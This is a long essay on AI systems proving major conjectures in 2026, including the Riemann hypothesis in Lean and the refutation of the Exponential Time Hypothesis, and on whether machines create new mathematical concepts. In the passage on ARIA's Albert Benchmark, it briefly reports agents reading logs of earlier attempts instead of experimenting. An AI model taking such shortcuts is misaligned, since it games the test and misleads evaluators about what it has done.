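Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine trying many constructions and getting lucky. He also bet that harder cases would soon follow.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 percent of these and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so Gowers's explanation does not cover most of them. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than 90 percent. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

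A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis stood out. The full Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how accurately a certain formula predicts the number of primes. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is never much larger than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out errors as large as x^0.99, or x to any other fixed power below 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that, for some fixed power below 1, the error is never much larger than x to that power.

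Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, calls the proof's implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), because most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but the experts who examined this one found hidden connections between old concepts instead. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech describes it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques, so people contributed a good part of the material as well as the question.

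In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, but it would be unfair to hold that against the model, since most human papers also combine known ideas. The complexity theorist William Gasarch mocks the complaint in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He writes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well, then adds that he is kidding.

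The experts' verdict shows that the problem required a connection between existing ideas rather than the new concept specialists had thought they lacked. That connection may still become a concept if mathematicians can use it to join the same ideas in other problems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which their models had found. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a problem in logic. An example is

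(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w),

where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Cleverer methods than trying them all exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward the hypothesis that every method needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from minor factors, it takes time 2 to the power of a constant times

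n · log log n / √(log n).

The fraction multiplying n shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, a half when n is 2²⁵⁶, and a sixteenth when n is 2^65,536. It eventually falls below any fixed c, which is enough for the refutation.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that could fit in a computer's memory. An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's, which runs each program and scores the outcome, would therefore have rated it no better than exhaustive search, so only a proof could show that it was an improvement.

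Fortnow says more about the algorithm's consequences than about the ideas behind it, but Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs by the time he wrote, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Specialists could hardly have reworked the argument so quickly if it had rested on a large amount of unfamiliar theory. But people's understanding is uneven. The online archive that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

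Like Abel's theorem on equations of degree five, the refutation settled an old question and left people to work out what to ask next. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, but that argument no longer holds. The new algorithm also doesn't help with some well-known problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. An anonymous commenter under Fortnow's post suggested defining a new class for problems that translate without much growth. If researchers find that class useful, a machine's result will have led a person to define a new concept.

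### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that when he checked the proof, every file compiled and the final theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Six checkers accepted the shorter version.

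Selection does not explain this result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. After AI's earlier successes, they could reasonably ask whether it was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

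The general strategy comes from Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 gave an elementary proof of a related hypothesis about the number of points on certain curves. His method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every point it needs to count, and zero several times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats. So if it has a root repeated m times at each of N points, then

N ≤ D / m,

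and a larger m gives a better bound.

Repeated roots have no obvious counterpart for the primes. Testing for one involves taking a derivative, and it is unclear what differentiating a whole number would mean. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the primes. This led them to try imitating repeated roots with a chain of *theta lifts*, which are known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links for primes up to X. Alpöge picked out that length as the detail most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

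This is the strongest candidate so far for a concept that came at least partly from a machine. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both known, but a general way to imitate repeated roots among whole numbers could be useful well beyond this theorem. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that the company Axiom extended the method to further versions of the hypothesis within ten days, though its result still depends on three published theorems. These versions are very close to the original problem, and Alpöge had expected the extension, so it is only weak evidence that the idea will be useful for more distant problems.

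The account of the idea is also provisional. Alpöge says he is not an expert in some of the mathematics involved and that parts of his description paraphrase a summary by Claude.

### How well people understand it

Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses. The guide proves none of these outright, but the Lean files contain a complete proof. McBurnett lists a later 45-page outline of the shortened version and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states which steps it assumes. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading advocate of Lean, said in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

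Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37. In one respect it is much harder to learn from than AlphaGo's move, because mathematicians are still working out what its main steps are. Anyone watching AlphaGo's match could see the move, and only the reasons for it were obscure.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he found that the Riemann proof covers more fields than any of the others, the equivalent of 12 fields used equally, and that 29 percent of the links between its steps join different fields. As far as mathematicians can tell, Zador writes, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He recalls that Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics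 or a new connection between areas, and what people know so far fits the second possibility.

But the map cannot show that the proof contains nothing new. Zador's method assigns every file to one of the 35 existing fields according to the names in the file, so it would assign even a new concept to an existing field. The sample is also small, and the proof's enormous length may account for some of its breadth.

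### Should people have to understand a proof?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think something essential is missing. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they point out that until recently people could usually prove a theorem only if they had grasped the ideas that make it true. They could then pass those ideas on, and anyone who followed the proof could check it for themselves.

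Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why mathematicians can still rely on them is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. On this account, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable one is an approximation. De Toffoli and Duede want mathematicians to reconsider that ideal now that machines produce formal proofs in bulk. They think a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people understanding.

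Their argument is weaker on certainty than on understanding. Rubinstein published the scripts for the Riemann proof, so anyone with enough computing power can run them to check it. People still have to read the theorem statements because, as Gasarch warns, Lean may verify a different theorem from the one they had in mind. But those statements are short, and Rubinstein explains why they express the intended theorems. Szeider did the same for OpenAI's refutation.

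Readable proofs also carry risks. Another mathematician's 940-page attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

De Toffoli and Duede are right, though, that someone who knows only that a Lean file compiles has learned nothing they can use on the next problem. In the knot study, nobody needed to understand the network because mathematicians wrote the proof themselves, but in this case nobody fully understands the proof.

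Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, treats understanding as later work that a correct proof still needs. He divides problem solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The field absorbs it into its textbooks and standard methods.

In the fifth stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. Progress on one stage used to bring progress on the others, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure all of them. AI can now speed up the first two stages far more than the rest. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified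 it.

The history of Stepanov's method supports Tao's view. André Weil had already proved the theorem about curves in the early 1940s, using deep algebraic geometry. Stepanov's 1969 proof added little by the standard of solving open problems, but his simpler argument, rather than Weil's, led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some mathematicians think the problem of AI proofs arriving before understanding will largely solve itself. The argument was already under way in September, after OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Gowers and Scott Armstrong hold that the only change is that understanding now comes a few weeks after the proof instead of before it. The same essay quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain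 them. The essay says it does not assume this and argues only that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before they accept a proof.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gowers and Armstrong's prediction fits the unit distance and 3-SAT results well. Doğan also has a point, since Gasarch reports that Fortnow got a clearer version of another of OpenAI's October proofs by asking Claude. But Tao finds that AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and novel ones hastily. Polished text can also hide which steps were difficult, whereas a human author's extra care or apologetic remarks show readers where to slow down. Two weeks have not been enough for the Riemann proof, but that is very little time for a result of this size.

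Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies instead that he welcomes true and useful theorems whether or not people understand them. That is reasonable if the aim is to apply a theorem, but it helps less in judging whether the proof contains a concept, because mathematicians cannot reuse an idea that nobody has identified.

### Finding a concept in an unread proof

The Riemann proof could well contain concepts that nobody has extracted. Lean requires a definition for every new object, so one of the proof's nearly 1.5 million declarations may define something as useful as the Euler characteristic. Most will be useful only within this proof. Researchers faced a similar problem with AlphaZero, where they had to find, among many candidate concept vectors, the few that could help a learner.

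Counting how often a proof uses a definition is easy, but routine definitions would score highly too. Measuring how much the proof has been shortened looks more promising, since a good concept often replaces pages of calculation. Sernau's version is more than 200 times shorter than the original, but much of what it cut may have been waste. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) quotes Alpöge as betting that most of the original was unnecessary. It would be more telling to find a single definition in the short version whose removal made the proof long again.

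Gasarch mentions *barrier* results, which show that a class of techniques cannot settle a particular problem. A proof that settles such a problem must use something outside that class. The proof would be unusually objective evidence of a new technique, at least relative to those the barrier covers, and people could recognize this before they understood the proof.

A direct test would be to give a candidate definition from the proof to mathematicians or other models working on different problems. A second group would get an equally difficult definition from the same proof, because any hint from a successful proof might encourage people to persist. If the first group solved more problems, the candidate would meet the usual standard for a new concept.

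Another sign of understanding an idea is knowing where it stops working. Within weeks of the unit distance disproof, Sawin could explain why the same approach runs into difficulties with the distinct distances problem. Nobody can yet say where the chain of theta lifts stops working.

An earlier episode shows how hard it can be to say where a concept came from. In the summer of 2026, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made a large advance on a related problem. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician based in France, then confirmed the advance using a different, more intuitive approach and obtained further results. Lamzouri compares Claude's work to heavy machines pulling a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully because they want to know how it came to be there. His further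 results may owe more to his own approach than to any idea in Claude's argument.

Something similar may happen with the full proof. Alpöge thinks its difficulty shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the 17 million lines may not contain the missing concepts. The proof may be so long because Claude lacked them too, and whoever finds a short proof will have had to invent them.

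## What the cases share and where they differ

The table puts the same four questions to every case.

| Case | What had people fixed? | What could the machine change? | What did it return? | Who turned the find into a concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The rules of Go, winning, human games to imitate | Its estimates of moves and positions | Moves | Players, who named and explained the new strategies |
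| Attack on KataGo | The rules, a frozen opponent, winning | Its own play | Games won by capturing rings | Kellin Pelrine, who learned the trick and used it elsewhere |
| AlphaZero's chess | The rules, winning and, later, the form a concept could take | The network's weights | Moves and activations | Researchers extracted vectors, but nobody has defined what they mean |
| Signature of a knot | The invariants and the target | The network's weights | Predictions, from which people got a shortlist of inputs | Mathematicians, who defined the natural slope |
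| Murmurations | The curves, their aₚ values, the rank as target | The weights of a simple statistical model | Accurate predictions | Number theorists, who averaged the data and named the waves |
| FunSearch | The skeleton and the score | One short function | Larger cap sets and readable programs | Researchers, who noticed the symmetry and built it into the search |
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and the evaluator | Most of a program, including how it searches | Better objects and the programs that found them | Mathematicians, in a few cases such as Nikodym sets |
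| Unit distances | The conjecture and the rules of logic | Any objects, definitions and methods | A counterexample with a proof | Nobody yet, though mathematicians simplified the proof |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | The conjecture and the rules of logic | Any objects, definitions and methods | A proof that joins known ideas | Nobody yet |
| 3-SAT | The hypothesis and the rules of logic | Any objects, definitions and methods | A faster algorithm with a proof | Nobody yet |
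| Riemann hypothesis | The conjecture, the rules of logic, some of the strategy | Any objects, definitions and methods | 17 million lines of Lean | Nobody yet, though Levent Alpöge has described a candidate |

What the machine could change grew enormously between AlphaGo and the Riemann proof. The question came from people every time.

### Strong search or new frames?

One could argue from the table that these discoveries all came from strong search. People chose the rules, the question and what would count as an answer, and they can describe the discoveries they have understood in existing terms. Move 37 is a shoulder hit one line higher than usual. The natural slope is a ratio of quantities that topologists already measured. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about physics in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* They sort discoveries into new solutions, new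 laws and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They list several examples by AI for each of the first two, but only a question mark for new frameworks.

But people understand a discovery by connecting it to what they already know, so the discoveries they have understood were bound to fit the old vocabulary. An unfamiliar concept would probably still be among the things nobody can explain, such as AlphaZero's concept vectors or most of the Riemann proof. So the fact that the understood discoveries fit the old vocabulary is weaker evidence for the search reading than it seems.

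A field can reorganise itself around a plain result, so a discovery's effects on experts don't by themselves show that it was a new frame. The case for new frames usually starts with those effects. Go professionals revised their openings, number theorists looked for murmurations in one family after another, and complexity theorists lost an assumption that many of their results relied on. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley produced a plain result in 1887, when they failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein later offered special relativity instead. The measurement gave physicists a reason to rethink but contained neither theory, and the refutation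 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks more like that measurement than like relativity.

A better argument is that many human frames also began as a recombination of known ideas. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, describes how little of the algebra in special relativity was new. If one observer gives an event the time t and the position x, an observer moving at speed v gives it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

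where c is the speed of light. Physicists had this formula before Einstein's paper of 1905, and Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time". Einstein derived it from two postulates and said that t′ was simply time, so that two synchronised clocks will disagree if one of them goes on a journey and comes back. The formula stayed the same, and the frame changed completely.

So having only familiar parts doesn't count against a machine's discovery. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan takes roughly this view of the unit distance disproof, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. He grants that the disproof combined ideas already in the literature, but calls it real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions. That seems fair, but introducing small abstractions to answer Erdős's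 question still falls some way short of posing a new one.

### Is everything search?

Anyone who says that the 2026 proofs were only search inside a given space should specify the space. If it is the space of all proofs, the description also fits almost all other mathematics, including Galois's work, because every written mathematical argument is a string of symbols and so was in that space from the start. The space of all programs has the same problem.

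In Wiggins's account of creativity, every conceptual space lies inside a universe, U, of all possible concepts, and the rules R pick out the part of U that a community recognises as its own. If R picked out all of U, a transformation would have nothing to add, because nothing would lie outside the space. The set of all proofs is about as close to U as mathematics gets, so calling a proof exploratory because it belongs to that set doesn't distinguish it from any other proof.

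Wiggins also accepts that transformation is a kind of search. The rules R and the search strategy T are written in some language, and any other set of rules is another string in that language. A system can therefore search among sets of rules, given higher-level rules for which sets are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which are worth having. At a minimum, a new set is worth having if it makes available at least one new concept that is valuable under the old evaluation E. On this account, a discovery can be both search and transformation, and the question is whether the machine was searching for objects or for rules.

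The cases differ in what each system searched for. During a match, AlphaGo searched for moves. FunSearch searched for priority functions, and AlphaEvolve often searched for whole search programs. These are strategies for getting around a space, so both systems changed T, which Wiggins counts as a change in one creator's technique, not a paradigm shift. In the cap set work, people made the changes to R. FunSearch's researchers narrowed it by admitting only symmetric sets, and Lu widened it by allowing building blocks that contain lines.

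The unit distance construction is harder to classify. If keeping the number system fixed was a rule of the specialists' space, the model changed R and left E unchanged, as Kekulé did, but if it was only a habit, the model changed T. Jacob Tsimerman had at least considered changing the number system, which suggests that keeping it fixed was a habit.

Wiggins adds that a creator can transform a space only if it is in some sense aware of the rules it is applying. Without that awareness, a successful change of rules is only an accident, which Wiggins would call serendipitous. AlphaGo fails this condition because it was not aware of the proverbs its moves contradicted. OpenAI's model comes closer because its written reasoning includes the possibility of exploiting the size of the number systems.

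"Inside the given space" is more useful if it means "likely to be reached" with the methods and habits people had at the time. This likelihood is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes estimate it. AlphaGo's network estimated it for move 37, and Timothy Gowers's list of hints serves a similar purpose for proofs. But an improbable result doesn't require new understanding. Someone who guesses the code of a four-digit padlock on the first try has beaten the same odds as move 37 without learning anything about padlocks.

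A new frame makes many other ideas likely. After Galois, it was natural to ask which groups cannot be broken down. Murmurations have had this effect to a modest degree, because people now know what to plot for other families. The 48-term method for multiplying matrices has had very little such effect so far.

### What a fixed score hides

The game programs, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve all kept whatever did better on a score that people had chosen. Such systems cannot detect when changing the score itself would be an improvement. If AlphaGo's training had produced an idea for a better game than Go, the idea would not have helped AlphaGo win at Go, so nothing in the training would have preserved it.

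Zahavy makes a version of this argument about general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Newton's theory was already extremely accurate. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, its basic assumption that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that worked by reducing its prediction error would have had little error to reduce. It might also have explained the drift with Vulcan, since adding a planet is a much simpler change than curving space and time.

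Einstein also reached the new theory by way of a flawed draft. The 1913 version had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, and it got Mercury's orbit wrong. A search that regularly discards its worst-scoring candidates, as FunSearch does, would very likely have thrown it out long before 1915.

Some new frames do start with a glaring error. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) takes up the case of Max Planck, who in 1900 faced a law of classical physics which implied that a hot body gives off infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck assumed that energy is exchanged only in discrete amounts,

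E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. Nothing in classical mechanics suggested this, but a score based on fitting the measurements would have rewarded it immediately. A fixed score can therefore lead a system to new rules, provided that the old ones fail badly enough on that score. It gives no push at all towards a new standard of success.

The cases are therefore weak evidence that machines cannot change the question. If a pupil has only ever sat multiple-choice exams, the marks are not evidence that the pupil can or cannot write a good exam question. The 2026 proofs are slightly more informative, because a language model can write that a conjecture is the wrong thing to ask about. But OpenAI's October release counted the problems its model had settled, so proposing a better problem would not have added to the count.

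Zahavy goes further and argues that language models are structurally incapable of the leap to new axioms. On this view, a current model could plausibly deduce general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and it might even notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the equations of electromagnetism. But it lacks anything like the simulated physical experience that let Einstein imagine what a falling observer would feel. This argument is hard to reconcile with mathematics, where Galois changed the frame without simulating physical experience.

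Shalyt and colleagues give a more plausible account of the gap. They think current systems lack the ability to pose the right question or pick the right principle, and they treat this ability as a skill developers could try to build. They also point out that a theory with explicit parts can enter a crisis because physicists can see which assumption has failed, whereas a black-box predictor that fails can only be retrained.

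### Who gets the credit?

People named most of the concepts in the table that have names. The machines may still have contributed concepts, and two historical precedents support opposite conclusions about whether they did.

Galois got the credit for groups, which he had used before later mathematicians defined and explained them. For relativity, physicists instead credit Einstein, who explained what the formula for t′ meant, although Lorentz and Poincaré had the formula first.

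Most of the machine finds resemble the formula before Einstein interpreted it. FunSearch's program contained a symmetry, and the knot network's predictions depended on three particular inputs, but neither system made further use of these features. People worked out what the features were and then used them. The Riemann proof may be closer to the Galois precedent. Claude used the chain of theta lifts, with some guidance from Alpöge, and mathematicians may spend years working out how to state the idea clearly.

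FunSearch got less far without the symmetry restriction, and without FunSearch nobody was looking for that symmetry. Credit can't sensibly be divided into percentages when both contributions were necessary, so Ernest Davis's attempt to do that for the symmetry is hard to defend.

### Three tests

Three tests make the comparison less subjective. The first is whether people can state the discovery briefly in the old vocabulary, the second is whether it helps with other problems, and the third is whether the machine changed the question. The table gives the results of the first two.

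| Find | Brief in the old vocabulary? | Helps with other problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Early three-three invasion | Yes | Yes, in many games |
| Ring attack | Yes | Yes, against several programs |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Not so far | Probably, in new positions |
| Natural slope | Yes | Yes, including Dehn surgery |
| Murmurations | Yes | Yes, in many other families |
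| FunSearch's symmetry | Yes | Only in finding other admissible sets |
| 48-term method | Yes, but not why it works | Not so far |
| Unit distance construction | Yes | Not so far, and two related problems resist it |
| Quasi-Riemann proof | Yes, according to experts | Too early to say |
| 3-SAT algorithm | Probably, given the simpler proofs | Only those that translate into 3-SAT without much growth |
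| Chain of theta lifts | Only roughly | Only close relatives of the Riemann hypothesis |

None of the cases passes the remaining test. AlphaEvolve came closest, with the polynomial inequality, but the researchers posed the new question.

The vocabulary test is not very decisive. Special relativity would have passed it, since a physicist in 1904 could write down the formula for t′ and call it a convenient fiction. A discovery that can be described in existing terms today may still turn out to mean something new. Failing the test also proves little, because nonsense would fail it.

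A better guide to whether a discovery is a concept is whether it helps with other problems. By that test, the natural slope, murmurations and the three-three invasion are the clearest concepts in the table. People formulated all three, and the invasion was new only in its timing. A system would show a new frame by changing the question, but most of these systems never had a chance to do that.

### A game like Go, and relativity from 1911

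A task that requires changing the frame would provide better evidence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed two. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential but says that true invention would mean coming up with a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". His other proposal, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, is to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. He would accept success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

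The game test fits the definition of a frame very well, because a game is a set of objects, permitted steps and a standard of success. For the same reason, inventing a game is trivial, since noughts and crosses on a bigger board would count. The test therefore depends on the words "deep" and "elegant", and people have been finding out how deep Go is for some 3,000 years. Testers could judge depth faster by training programs on the new game and counting the levels of skill between a beginner and the best program. But once they specify that score, a system can search for games that do well on it, and people will have fixed the standard again. Leaving the verdict to human players avoids this, but it takes a long time and fashion has some influence on the result.

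The relativity test has the advantage of a known answer. A second-hand discovery would still count, since Boden holds that a theory of creativity has to explain ideas that are new to their creator, even if others had them first.

The 1911 cutoff is a bigger problem. Einstein realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity and published the idea that year, so a complete library up to 1911 already contains the leap that Zahavy considers the hard part. The model would mostly be left with the long work of finding equations that fit, which Zahavy thinks it could plausibly do. A cutoff before 1905 would be much more demanding.

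The wording of the task matters too. A tester who asks for a theory of gravity that treats all observers alike, however they are moving, has already supplied the question that Einstein had to come up with himself, when almost nobody thought Newton's theory needed replacing.

In one early attempt, according to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is quite close to the idea of light quanta. But the model could not develop this idea, and it mostly failed, even though Hla had also given it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

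*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in astronomy. A very small model, with 110 million parameters, occasionally produced remarks about a moving Earth despite having no heliocentric texts in its training. But a version without special training in Earth-centred astronomy made such remarks more often than a version with it, which suggests that they were stray combinations of words rather than an argument against the old system.

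It is also difficult to keep later information out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, yet the model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Such details can get in when libraries misdate documents, editors add modern introductions to old books, or modern transcription software inserts modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this leakage by questioning a model on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal leakage, but the test can miss leakage about earlier events, because the model may have learned a correct answer from a later account.

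Talkie's cutoff is too late for the relativity test, but it allows others, such as whether a model can anticipate Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Its most striking result so far is a more modest one. After being shown some examples of Python, a programming language created decades after the cutoff, Talkie wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding function. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be far weaker than the ones that produced the 2026 proofs, but those were all trained on text about Einstein, so for now testers have to choose between a model that is too weak and one that was trained on the answers.

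Disguising the answers is one way round this, but it works unevenly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials with the real names left in, but in only 48 percent, no better than guessing, when the names were replaced. The exception was relativity, where it still picked Einstein every time because the expression √(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the variables are called. The model is small by current standards, so the result is better evidence of how hard such tests are to design than of what the best systems could do.

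Testers can instead invent a world that no existing text describes. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, has built the Albert Benchmark, in which AI agents have to discover the hidden rules of artificial worlds. In some early runs, agents that could see logs of previous attempts tried to read them instead of experimenting. Mullainathan and colleagues had already tried a simpler test. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains that they wanted to distinguish systems that understand something from those that merely predict it well. They gave a model simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and 张 reports that it produced a different wrong law for each one.

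An agent that does well in an artificial world will have found rules that nobody could have taught it, but the testers will have told it that there were rules to find.

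## What this implies for interpretability research

Researchers who study a neural network's internals do not know what kind of parts its computation divides into, or whether it divides neatly at all, whereas an AI agent exploring an artificial world can assume that someone put rules there. This is a problem both for reading unfamiliar concepts out of a network, as Schut and colleagues tried to do with AlphaZero, and for the hope that AI research agents will find better units of analysis than the features and circuits people use now.

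### What a search for directions can find

Most methods for finding concepts in a network look for directions in its activations. Examples include linear probes, Schut and colleagues' method for extracting concept vectors, and *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from another network's activations, so that a few of them are enough to describe each input. All three return directions whatever the network has learned, because their designers decided in advance that a concept would be a direction.

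Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A probe for each day would work well, because no other day lies as far in that day's direction. A researcher would then have seven accurate probes and might never notice the circle. If the network finds the day three days after Saturday by moving three places around the circle, the probes would not explain how it does so.

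Some newer tools answer in words, so they need not assume that a concept is a direction. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) describes several, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Because these tools use the vocabulary people already have, they can at best paraphrase a concept that has no word.

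### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for such concepts. Like the AlphaZero chess study, which Been Kim also worked on, it starts from a picture of machine and human knowledge as overlapping sets.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue, in part, that familiar labels mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call it something like sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They also think that because a word has to be useful, it tends towards the right level of detail. "Doomscroll", for example, succeeded because it is neither as specific as a word for the exact arrangement of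 the chairs around one table, which nobody needs, nor as general as "thing", which conveys very little.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model converts every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers freeze the rest of the model and train only the new word's embedding. They train it on pairs of responses, so that a prompt containing the word leads to the preferred response in each pair. The model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

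They tried this on Gemma, a small Google model, with three concepts:

- One word meant keeping to a requested length. Without it, Gemma never produced the long answers requested in the test. With it, many more of its answers were long enough.
- Another meant variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. Guessing at random would give 69 percent after only ten. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
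- A third stood for whatever Gemma itself considers a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Asked for "extremely good" answers using the new word, Gemma produced ones that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused to give one.

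The researchers used the first two words to teach human concepts to a machine. They used only the third to get a concept from the machine, and they learned little from it except that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which they could also have found by reading the scores.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further by asking the model what its new words meant. They checked each answer by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. The table gives results for some of their seven simple concepts, as a percentage of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. A second model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

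| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
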